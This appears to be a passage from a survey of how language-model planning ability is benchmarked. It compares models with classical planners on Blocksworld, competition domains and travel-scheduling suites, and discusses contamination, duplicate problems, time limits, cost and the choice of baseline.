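Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025), in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, compared the scraped puzzles with newly generated ones from Countdown, a more general game that allows any target and any number of inputs. The table gives their results for four inputs, as percentages. "Best of five" counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

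| Method and model | Game of 24, best of five | Countdown, best of five | Game of 24, average | Countdown, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, Qwen | 83 | 28 | 47 | 9 |
| Tree of Thoughts, Llama | 90 | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| Tree of Thoughts, DeepSeek | 77 | 20 | 28 | 4 |
| Chain of thought, Qwen | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, Llama | 32 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Chain of thought, DeepSeek | 48 | 13 | 18 | 4 |

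Katz and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the scraped puzzles in training. That is plausible, but the new puzzles are harder too, because their targets have fewer solutions. A model trained on puzzles with a target of 24 will also have learned useful steps, such as 4 × 6 and 3 × 8, without having memorised any particular puzzle.

A cleaner test would use new Game of 24 puzzles of the same difficulty, but the game has too few puzzles for that. Playing-card values from 1 to 13 give only 1,820 combinations of four numbers, and some have no solution. The table therefore shows that success on the scraped puzzles doesn't carry over to similar new ones, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from contamination.

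Countdown has far more puzzles when it uses more numbers, and each puzzle has a larger search space. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which builds a reasoning test on six-number Countdown, puts the number of solvable puzzles at about 12 million. Six numbers can be ordered in 720 ways, bracketed in 42 ways and combined with 4⁵ = 1,024 choices of operations, which gives about 31 million expressions, many of them equivalent. Four numbers give only 24 × 5 × 64 = 7,680 expressions. In Katz and colleagues' tests, Tree of Thoughts, chain of thought and direct answers all scored below 10% once a puzzle had more than four numbers.

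Some researchers consider contamination unavoidable and would rather make tests harder or more realistic. Katz and colleagues agree that models shouldn't be able to pass tests by memorisation, but warn that harder tests often mix several skills in one score or rely on a model's judgement instead of a validator. Newly generated formal problems can avoid both problems.

### When new problems are old ones with new names

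A generator can make memorised answers almost useless. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes generators for 44 reasoning tasks, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even if a model's training data contained a trillion problems from one task, the chance that a new problem was among them would be below one in a thousand. The researchers claim only that this protects against memorising exact problems, and they regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as a real ability.

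But such counts can exaggerate the variety. BeyondBench counts more than 10¹⁸ Tower of Hanoi problems with 3 to 12 disks, partly because the pegs can be labeled with different letters. Relabeling the pegs doesn't change the puzzle, and 12 disks can be arranged on three pegs in only 3¹² = 531,441 ways.

Katz and colleagues point out the same weakness in PDDL generators, which can produce problems that differ only in the names of their objects. For example, three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, which gives 13 × 12 = 156 problems whose start and goal differ. Each problem appears six times under different block names, so only 26 are distinct.

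Suppose a researcher trains a model on a random 80% of the 156 problems and tests it on the rest. A test problem is new in structure only if its five renamed copies are also in the test set, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Nearly every test problem therefore has a copy in the training set, although no two problems have the same text. To prevent this, a program can check whether renaming the objects turns one problem into another, and put all copies of a problem in the same set.

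Another common approach is to train on small problems and test on larger ones, but more objects don't always make a problem harder. Katz and colleagues describe a test set with 7 to 20 blocks and plans of at most ten actions. Moving a block takes two actions, so no plan can move more than five blocks, and the rest stay where they are. They recommend splitting the problems by plan length or number of objects, then checking that the test problems are more complex.

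Debnath and colleagues' Blocksworld pool may favor problems with short plans and include repeats. They generated 40 problems at each of five sizes and kept those that a limited search could solve. The search solved all 40 two-block problems but only nine of the 40 eight-block problems, presumably ones with short plans. Two blocks can be arranged in only three ways, so the two-block problems almost certainly include many repeats. If the 40 problems in the renaming experiment resemble this pool, fewer than 40 of them are distinct.

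### Training on plans and testing on new domains

The split between training and test data matters even more when a model is trained on planning problems. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, and it solved only about 20% of 600 others. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on 4,000 problems in each of eight domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions, and used four kinds of test set to see how far its ability extended. The table shows the average results after basic training on problems and plans.

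| Test set | Valid plans | Executable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains, plans of 3–16 actions | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same domains, plans of 17–32 actions | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Two new domains | 0% | 20.1% |
| Disguised Blocksworld and Logistics | 0% | 0% |

On longer Blocksworld problems, the share of valid plans fell from 98.5% to 13.5%, so a test with only the first set would have suggested that the model had mastered planning when it hadn't. The share fell least, from 100% to 66%, in Childsnack, where the task is to make sandwiches for children with and without allergies. The children can eat in any order, so a longer plan mostly repeats the same steps. The model handled the allergies well but often left some children out.

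The model may have failed on long problems partly because it had learned to write short plans. To test this, Huang and colleagues supplied the first 15 actions of each long plan, so that the rest was a familiar length. A version trained to write out the goal, the steps remaining, and each action's preconditions and effects improved from 23.8% to 54.2%. Length was therefore part of the problem, but the model still failed almost half the time. The prompt didn't give the state after the first 15 actions, so the model had to work that out too.

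Further training with the partial-credit reward raised the basic model's score on long problems from 34.8% to 41.5%. This training used a tenth of the long test set and left the rest for scoring, so long plans were no longer entirely new to the model. Ordinary training on the same extra problems gave 37.7%, so only part of the gain came from the reward. The model's 12.5% on the two new domains is better evidence of a general skill, because neither domain had appeared in training. Its score on the disguised domains stayed at zero.

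## Language models compared with classical planners

A model's score of 24% on a set of planning problems is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems are. Running a classical planner on the same problems can help. Any valid plan it finds proves that the problem is solvable, and the time it takes roughly indicates how much search the problem needs. Testers can also compare the cost of running the planner with the cost of running the model.

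A planner's failure is harder to interpret. If the planner runs out of time or memory, the problem may still have an easy solution that its heuristic misses.

A planner's perfect score can come from the way researchers chose the problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on robot tasks with safety rules, using only problems that the planner OPTIC had already solved. OPTIC would therefore score 100% on this test set however hard it was. PlanBench is similar, since Fast Downward supplies its reference plans. On such test sets, the planner's running time is more informative than its score.

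### o1-preview and Fast Downward in 2024

In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, Valmeekam and colleagues ran both on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. They then tried the two disguised versions of these problems and a set of 110 larger ones, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a longer version of the study, added Logistics and small Sokoban puzzles with one to four boxes.

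| Problems | Number | Solved by o1-preview | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% | 40 s |
| Blocksworld, misleading words | 600 | 52.8% | 83 s |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 600 | 37.3% | 111 s |
| Blocksworld, larger | 110 | 23.6% | – |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% | 84 s |
| Logistics, random strings | 200 | 52% | 167 s |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% | – |

Fast Downward solved every problem in the three 600-problem sets, taking an average of 0.265 seconds per problem on a personal computer. In the longer study, it took 0.12 seconds per problem on these sets and 0.13 on Logistics, again solving every problem. Compared with the 0.265-second average, o1-preview took about 150 times as long on plain Blocksworld and about 420 times as long on the version with random strings.

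The costs differed even more. Running the planner cost almost nothing, while o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems because OpenAI charged for its hidden reasoning tokens. GPT-4 cost $1.80 per 100 problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.44.

Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding one more "x is on y" fact to each goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. It defended one wrong answer by saying that a missing goal fact had been true earlier in the plan. When names were replaced with random strings, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones unsolvable. A complete planner can quickly determine whether such problems are solvable, since five blocks and a hand can be in only 866 states.

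In 2026, smaller models still had difficulty deciding whether a goal could be reached. Huang and colleagues gave open models files in which to record visited states and dead ends. Eight models could use the files, but seven of them were no more accurate overall on ACPBench Hard than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1's gains were real but neither general nor robust. The results on larger problems support this for o1-preview as it then was, but two details suggest that it was closer to solving them than its 23.6% success rate implies. Its use of reasoning tokens levelled off on harder problems, possibly because OpenAI had capped it. When a validator reported errors and the model could try again, it solved 98.2% of the 110 problems within seven rounds. This raised the total cost from $52 to $139 but lowered the cost per solved problem from about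 $2.00 to $1.29.

### Nine models on old competition problems

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models with the planner Fast Downward on 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. Fast Downward had ten minutes per problem and solved 91. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 59.

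| Domain | Task | Fast Downward | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Take passengers to their floors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks | Stack blocks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | Point satellites and take images | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Barman | Mix and serve drinks | 100% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Tidybot | Tidy a house with a robot | 89.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Claude solved 17 of 20 problems in Satellite but only one of 19 in Tidybot. Fast Downward's plans averaged 40 actions in both, so plan length can't explain the difference. In Satellite, taking each image is largely a separate task, whereas in Tidybot objects block the robot's path and its gripper has a short reach, so an early action can block a later one.

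The old problems had been public for years, and Goebel and Zips suspect that the models had seen the elevator domain in training. Even models without a reasoning mode did well in that domain. The answer format may have lowered other scores, because models had to give a reason and a confirmation for every action, and two Gemini models sometimes reached their output limit before finishing a plan.

### 360 new tasks for models and planners

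In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that reasoning models failed to compete with planners and used more computation. The same three researchers then tested newer models and found that the best of them could compete. They first published these results in 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* and revised the study in May 2026 to include more models and planners.

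The tasks come from eight domains of the 2023 planning competition's learning track, a contest for planners that can train on example problems from each domain. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each of these public domains, using the competition's range of sizes.

Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL and had one attempt, without tools. The prompt included a short checklist and two solved examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics, so the model couldn't copy a plan for the domain it was tested on. VAL checked every answer. Three planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included LAMA, a satisficing planner published in 2010 that uses landmarks, like those in ACPBench's questions, to guide its search, and Scorpion Maidu, an entrant in the 2023 competition.

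| System | Type | Tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Language model | 157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 155 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 |

The figures for R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the first version of the study. The share of tasks solved rose from 0% with GPT-3.5 to 68% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies have released stronger models since, so these totals probably understate what models could do by late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so one attempt per task isn't enough to establish which is better.

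Systems with nearly equal totals can have very different strengths. The next table gives the first version's results by domain, both with the original names and with all names replaced by random strings.

| Domain | Largest task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Childsnack | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
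| Floortile | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Transport | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Miconic | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA overall because of two domains, Spanner and Childsnack, where it solved 83 tasks to LAMA's 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 and GPT-5 solved 122. Each solved ten tasks in Floortile, including three that the other didn't.

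Spanner shows why a problem can be hard for a planner and easy for a model. A worker walks one way along a path, collects spanners and tightens nuts at a gate at the end. Each spanner works only once, and the worker can't go back for more. LAMA's estimates of the distance to the goal ignore delete effects, as in the first section's example, so they treat a used spanner as still usable. One spanner therefore seems enough for every nut, and the search detects the shortage only at the gate. A model that finds the rule "pick up every spanner on the way" avoids this problem and needs no search.

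Simple rules also produce valid plans in several other domains. In Miconic, for example, an elevator can collect and deliver passengers one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved only 23 of 45 Miconic tasks, probably because errors add up over plans of hundreds of actions. LAMA solved all 45, with plans of up to 1,438 actions.

### The same tasks with random names

Replacing every name with a random string had no effect on LAMA, which again solved 204 tasks. The number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 245 to 231, still ahead of LAMA. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and R1 from 157 to 93.

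Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight disguised domains, but its performance dropped little on the four it didn't recognise. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success, although a model might use a known method without naming its domain. These results are much stronger evidence that models work from the stated rules than the older Mystery Blocksworld scores, because the tasks are larger, newly generated and drawn from eight domains.

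Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer tasks overall with random names, but it solved 32 fewer in four domains and 23 more in the other four. In Blocksworld, it improved from 21 tasks solved to 28. Random names are very unlikely to make a task easier in themselves, so some of this may be chance. The model also used substantially more reasoning tokens when the names were random, which may have prevented mistakes it made on the plain versions.

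### Which planner to compare with

The conclusion can depend on which planner a language model is compared with. GPT-5 is level with LAMA but solves 29 fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu. If Corrêa and colleagues had compared Gemini 3.1 Pro only with LAMA, they would have reported a 41-task lead for the model.

Both planners are general programs that get no information about a domain except its PDDL file. A language model may have learned from textbooks, papers and code that discuss the same domain, so it might be fairer to compare it with a planner that has also learned about each domain. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) reports results for such a planner. It solved all 810 tasks from domains including Blocksworld, Childsnack, Miconic and Transport, while LAMA solved 521. Corrêa and colleagues used different tasks, but the result shows that a language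 model could beat LAMA in such domains and still fall well short of the best planning software.

A planner must also be able to read the whole problem. In one demonstration, Fan and colleagues compare their trained language model with a solver for PDDL2, an older version of the language. The solver's plan broke a rule about the order of two stacking actions, while the model's plan followed it. But the rule was written in PDDL3, which introduced such constraints, so the solver could not read it. OPTIC, a planner that supports these constraints, had already solved every problem in the test set. The demonstration shows the danger of leaving a safety rule out of a planner's input, but it is not evidence that planners are bad at following such rules.

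### How the time limit affects a planner's score

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report a much larger lead for a model. They compared Gemini 3 Pro with LAMA and an optimal planner, A\* with the LM-Cut heuristic, on 174 structured Blocksworld problems in PDDL. Each problem requires digging certain target blocks out of towers and, if there are several, stacking them in a given order. The planners had 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

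| What grows | Problems | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini plans that were optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and height of towers, and number of targets | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Number of towers, one target in each | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Height of towers, one target in all | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, two targets in each | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

Gemini solved 61 problems, LAMA solved 24, and A\* solved at most one. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model got past a computational limit that stopped the planners. Gemini solved problems that LAMA could not solve in a minute, but that time limit is particularly severe for this kind of problem.

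LAMA lists every concrete action before it starts searching. A Blocksworld problem with *n* blocks has 2*n*² of these, mostly one *stack* and one *unstack* for each ordered pair of blocks. On the problems with a single target, LAMA failed once the 12 towers were about 50 blocks high, although the shortest plan had only 69 actions. Those towers contain about 600 blocks, so LAMA had to list about 720,000 actions. It may have spent most of its one-minute limit doing this, so its failure is weak evidence that the problem requires a difficult search.

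How much a longer time limit would help depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If it grows with the square of the number of blocks, as this list does, 30 times as much time allows for about 5.5 times as many blocks. If each extra object doubles the work, the same increase allows for only about five more objects. A short limit therefore hurts a planner most on large problems that need little search, the kind Bohnet and colleagues used.

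The model had no such limit. It used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, or about 25,000 for its longest solution in the first set, which had 536 actions. At an assumed but plausible 100 tokens a second, that solution would take more than four minutes. Running the planners for 1, 5 and 30 minutes and reporting all three scores would show how much of Gemini's lead depends on the cut-off.

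### Computing power and money

Even with the same time limit, LAMA and the language models would use very different amounts of hardware. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, at least 125 times as much. OpenAI and Google don't publish what hardware GPT-5 and Gemini run on, but it is certainly far more than one core.

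In the first version of the study, running the models cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for R1. If these totals cover both the plain and the renamed tasks, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per task and R1 just over one cent. A year earlier, o1-preview had cost 42 cents for each of PlanBench's small problems. On this estimate, GPT-5, a stronger model, attempted much harder tasks for a third of that price.

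The classical planner LAMA was still better value than GPT-5. Assuming a processor core costs five cents per hour, a half-hour LAMA run costs 2.5 cents, and most easy problems take far less time. For the price of one GPT-5 attempt, a user could run five planners on a task for half an hour each. Different planners tend to fail on different domains, so together they might well solve more tasks than any one of them.

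More spending could also improve the model's results, since Corrêa and colleagues allowed it only one attempt. Repeated attempts, with the plan validator VAL rejecting bad plans, would raise its total, but a single run can't show by how much. A fair comparison would give the model and the planner the same budget in dollars or energy, with no restrictions on how it was used. The published totals instead compare a model in its ordinary form with a planner under ordinary competition rules. This is a reasonable way to measure progress, but it doesn't show which is more efficient. Corrêa and colleagues themselves say the models are orders of magnitude less efficient.

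### Guarantees and plan length

A classical planner is more trustworthy than a model with the same score, because only the planner guarantees that the plans it returns are valid. In the experiments, VAL makes up for this by checking the model's plans, and a user who has a PDDL description of the problem can do the same. Without that description, neither VAL nor a classical planner can run.

These totals count any valid plan, whatever its length. Corrêa and colleagues used only the first stage of LAMA, which stops at the first plan it finds, while the full program keeps looking for shorter ones. Language models often compare better on plan length than on coverage. In tests by Goebel and Zips, Fast Downward and o3-mini both solved all 20 Blocks problems, but Fast Downward's plans averaged 26.9 actions and o3-mini's averaged 18.5.

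Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's plans were often optimal. In most of their problems, however, a simple recipe gives the shortest plan: clear the blocks above each target, then stack the targets in order. Clearing *d* blocks takes 2*d* actions, and placing each target after the first takes two more. With *k* targets, the lowest cost is

2(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) + 2(*k* − 1)

In the smallest problem of the first set, one target has seven blocks above it and the other has three, which gives 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. Gemini found a plan of this length.

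The set with two targets in each tower is a better test because the shortest plan moves some targets straight to the new tower as they come free, without setting them on the table first. Only 5 of Gemini's 18 valid plans for these problems were optimal, and most of the others were 25% to 35% longer than the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model switches to a less efficient clearing method when the simple recipe no longer gives the best plan.

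LAMA sometimes found shorter plans than Gemini. With eight and ten towers in that set, LAMA's plans were optimal, while Gemini's were each 26 actions longer than necessary. With 20 towers, however, LAMA used 614 actions and Gemini used 302, while the shortest plan had 238.

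## Travel, meeting and scheduling tasks stated in everyday language

A request for a holiday within a budget leaves out most of the facts and rules a planner needs, all of which a PDDL problem would state. Whoever plans the trip has to look up flights, compare hotels and assume that the travellers don't want to eat at the same restaurant every night. Several benchmarks test language models on such requests, though some researchers doubt that the tasks involve planning in the technical sense.

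### A three-city trip

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) puts all the necessary information in the prompt, including flight connections from Google Flights and driving times from Google Maps. It has 1,600 problems about planning a trip through 3 to 10 European cities, 1,000 about meeting friends at different places during a day, and 1,000 about finding a meeting time that fits several calendars. A program extracts the dates, places and times from the model's answer and marks it correct only if they all match a stored solution.

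One of the trips lasts 14 days. The traveller wants to spend five days in Helsinki, five in Barcelona and six in Florence, and to meet a friend in Florence between day 9 and day 14. The only direct flights are between Helsinki and Barcelona and between Barcelona and Florence.

The stays add up to 16 days, but the benchmark counts each travel day in both cities, so the trip with two flights takes 14. No flight links Helsinki and Florence, so Barcelona must be in the middle, which leaves two of the six possible orders. If Florence comes first, the traveller leaves it on day 6 and misses the friend. The only solution is Helsinki on days 1–5, Barcelona on days 5–9 and Florence on days 9–14.

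GPT-4o proposed Barcelona on days 1–5, Helsinki on days 5–10 and Florence on days 10–14. The table compares its plan with the correct plan and the correct route in reverse.

| Check | Correct plan | Reversed route | GPT-4o's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days in total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five days in Helsinki | Yes | Yes | No, six |
| Five days in Barcelona | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Six days in Florence | Yes | Yes | No, five |
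| In Florence between days 9 and 14 | Yes | No | Yes |
| First flight exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second flight exists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks passed | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The reversed route passes 86% of the checks, but the traveller never meets the friend. NATURAL PLAN gives it no credit.

### Passing most checks but failing as a whole

Other suites report both an average-pass score, which is the share of checks passed, and an all-pass score, which is the share of plans that pass every check.

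In *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model uses six tools to search a closed database of about four million records on flights, distances, hotels, restaurants and attractions. The benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, each with a plan written by a person, so at least one solution exists. Every plan must also follow eight commonsense rules that aren't stated in the request. For example, it can't repeat a restaurant, include a made-up hotel or break a hotel's minimum-stay rule. Five kinds of "hard constraint" come from the request: budget, room type, room rules, cuisine and transport.

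The table gives the first results for GPT-4-Turbo on the 1,000 test requests. In one setting the model searched for information itself, and in the other the prompt contained everything it needed.

| Measure | With search tools | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense checks passed | 63.3% | 80.6% |
| Plans passing all commonsense checks | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Hard-constraint checks passed | 10.5% | 44.3% |
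| Plans passing all hard-constraint checks | 5.5% | 23.1% |
| Plans passing everything | 0.6% | 4.4% |

Much of the gap arises because small failure rates compound, as they do in long plans. If the eight checks were independent and each had an 80.6% pass rate, about 18% of plans would pass them all, close to the actual 15%. A single weakness can also limit the all-pass score. When given the information, GPT-4-Turbo followed the minimum-stay rule in only about a third of its plans, so at most about a third could have passed all eight checks.

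The gap remains in newer benchmarks. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing minute-by-minute itineraries for trips in China and filling shopping carts that meet a list of requirements. There are 120 tasks of each kind, and each requires the model to search a database. Some obstacles appear only during the search, such as a museum that is closed on the planned day or a coupon that makes a set of products with a higher list price the cheapest. A language model converts each itinerary to a fixed format, and ordinary code then checks it.

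The composite travel score in Qwen's *DeepPlanning* benchmark gives partial credit for following commonsense rules, but gives credit for the user's own requirements only if the plan meets them all. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 85.8 on this measure, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were fully correct. On the March 2026 leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower, at 83.2, but 61.5% of its itineraries were fully correct because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer plans. GPT-5.2 therefore ranks above Claude by composite score, although a traveller would get a usable itinerary from Claude far more often.

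*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 467 problems covering more than 30 kinds of task, from exam timetables to evacuations. Each prompt contains all the information needed. A language model marks each answer against a checklist, so the scores can be unreliable in the same ways as other model-judged results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 92.4% of the checks on average and passed all of them on 63.2% of the problems.

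One small error can make a plan fail. In one task, a workshop has to make 70 batches of goods in six shifts of up to 12 batches each, using materials that arrive daily. The model scheduled only 69. It left one slot empty on the second night, although there were 9 kg of material in stock, exactly enough for one batch of an order it started the next morning. Making that batch that night would have left room for the missing one.

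Zhao and colleagues also fault this plan for using 177 kg on the third day, when only 174 kg arrived. They seem to have overlooked the 9 kg left over from the day before, which the task doesn't forbid using. The plan still fails, but the mistake shows that checking a plan against prose rules can go wrong even when the rules are clear.

### First scores and recent ones

In 2024, no model reached 50% on any of NATURAL PLAN's three tasks, and all five models scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. Models have since come close to the maximum score, as the table shows.

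| Task | Best first score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| NATURAL PLAN, trips | 34.8% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 98.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| NATURAL PLAN, meetings | 47.0% (GPT-4) | 85.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| NATURAL PLAN, calendars | 48.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 93.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| TravelPlanner | 0.6% with tools, 4.4% without (GPT-4-Turbo) | 47.9% (a specially trained 30-billion-parameter Qwen model) |
| DeepPlanning, travel | 35.0% (GPT-5.2) | 61.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
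| DeepPlanning, shopping | 54.2% (GPT-5.2) | 61.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| PlanningBench | 63.2% (GPT-5.4) | – |

La Malfa and colleagues, who produced the recent NATURAL PLAN scores, consider the benchmark saturated. This is fair for the trip and calendar tasks, although they used a language model to grade answers, and it may have accepted some that the original exact matching would have rejected. Models still have some room to improve on the meeting tasks.

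DeepPlanning separates strong models much better than NATURAL PLAN does. Gemini 3 Flash, which solved nearly all the NATURAL PLAN trips, got only 5.9% of DeepPlanning's itineraries fully right. Changing the reasoning setting from off to high raised GPT-5.2's travel score from 0.4% to 35.0%. On the shopping tasks, the two leading models are within a point of each other. Changes in shopping scores over time are harder to interpret because Qwen corrected some of the answers between the benchmark's two versions. Companies have released stronger models since March 2026, so the top scores have probably risen.

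Scores on PlanningBench also vary widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 53.3% of the problems, DeepSeek R1 solved 33.1%, and the smallest Qwen models solved none.

The recent TravelPlanner score comes from a fairly small model, which solved 35.7% of the test requests before Zhao and colleagues trained it on 300 PlanningBench problems. If the prompt supplied all the information, this score should be compared with GPT-4-Turbo's 4.4%, not its 0.6%. Models have improved greatly either way, but we can't tell from a small model's score whether TravelPlanner still distinguishes between the strongest models.

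### Does the order of decisions matter?

La Malfa and colleagues class NATURAL PLAN's tasks as constraint satisfaction rather than planning. Sudoku is a typical constraint satisfaction problem, since each digit limits the others but the solver can fill the cells in any order. In planning, an action changes the situation and therefore which actions can follow. For example, a hand can't lift an orange block until it has moved the yellow block on top of it.

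To choose a baseline for a problem, Katz and colleagues suggest asking whether the order of decisions matters. If it doesn't, they recommend a constraint solver or a SAT solver, which looks for a way to make a logical formula true, instead of a planner. Being able to write a problem in PDDL or as a logical formula doesn't show which tool suits it. Even Sudoku can be written in PDDL, and some planners have worked by turning planning problems into logical formulas since the 1990s.

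An itinerary always lists events in order, so the test is whether an earlier event changes what is possible later. In the three-city trip, a flight changes only where the traveller is and so which flights can come next. The number of flights is known from the start, and the order of the cities determines the dates. A solver can put Florence last before it decides anything else. Even ten cities have only about 3.6 million possible orders, few enough for a computer to check them all.

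The task of meeting friends is closer to planning, because travel and waiting use up the day. In one NATURAL PLAN problem, Joseph is free from 4:15 to 6:30 pm and needs 105 minutes, while Andrew is free from 4:30 to 6:15 pm and needs 30. Nobody can meet both, since a meeting with Joseph ends at 6:00 at the earliest, too late to start with Andrew, and one with Andrew ends at 5:00 at the earliest, too late to start with Joseph. A third friend, John, is free in the morning, so the most friends anyone can meet is two. The stored solution is to meet John and Joseph, though meeting John and Andrew would be just as good.

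| Task | What the model chooses | Does order matter? | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATURAL PLAN, calendars | One time slot | No | A program that tries every slot |
| NATURAL PLAN, trips | The order of the cities | Only through the traveller's location | Constraint solver |
| NATURAL PLAN, meetings | Whom to meet and when | Yes | Route-scheduling program or a planner that handles time |
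| TravelPlanner | Cities, transport, hotels, meals | Mostly no | Constraint solver |
| DeepPlanning, travel | A timed route with bookings | Partly, since each stop affects the next | Constraint solver with times and routes |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Products and coupons | No | Constraint solver that minimises cost |
| PlanningBench | Depends on the task | Varies | Depends on the task |

PlanningBench has an optional group of "stateful" rules that depend on earlier actions, but these rules don't always require a planner. In the workshop problem, each day's stock depends on earlier shifts. A constraint solver can handle this by requiring that, on each day, total use so far not exceed total deliveries so far.

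In *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a broader view of planning, defining it by constraints as well as states, outcomes, a goal and a sequence of actions or a policy. Planning a trip or a set of meetings can meet this definition. The survey also includes calendar scheduling, which fits poorly because its answer is a single time rather than a sequence of actions.

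The choice of baseline affects what a score means. Xie and colleagues compared their models with a greedy search that minimised cost. Its plans met all the hard constraints in 31.8% of cases, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo when it was supplied with the information, but none of the greedy search's plans passed all the commonsense checks. A constraint solver would be a much stronger baseline because it can undo choices that lead to conflicts.

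In La Malfa and colleagues' tests on NATURAL PLAN, giving GPT-5-mini access to a PDDL planner raised its score from 24% to 53% on meetings, from 88% to 93% on calendars and from 2% to 8% on trips. The gain was largest on meetings, where order matters most, which fits the distinction between planning and constraint satisfaction. However, the calendar score had little room to improve, and the trip labels were ambiguous. The planner also raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0% to 34% on Childsnack, the sandwich-making domain, which La Malfa and colleagues class as closer to constraint satisfaction. A planner can therefore help with such problems too, though a constraint solver might help more.

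A high score on trip or shopping-cart tasks is good evidence that a model can find choices that fit together, but weaker evidence that it can follow a long chain of changing states. One of Zhao and colleagues' training results also suggests this. Training on PlanningBench raised the Qwen model's score from 38% to 53% on Collie, a non-planning benchmark that tests whether a model follows constraints in its writing. The training may have taught the model to keep track of many requirements at once, or simply to follow instructions more carefully.

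### What everyday requests add

These tasks also test abilities that formal domains don't. A model has to work out what the user wants, notice which facts are missing from the request and find them. In DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, users often leave out their clothing size, and the model has to look it up. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) adds conversations in which a model must ask about unstated preferences. It also includes requests that the model can't fulfil with its tools.

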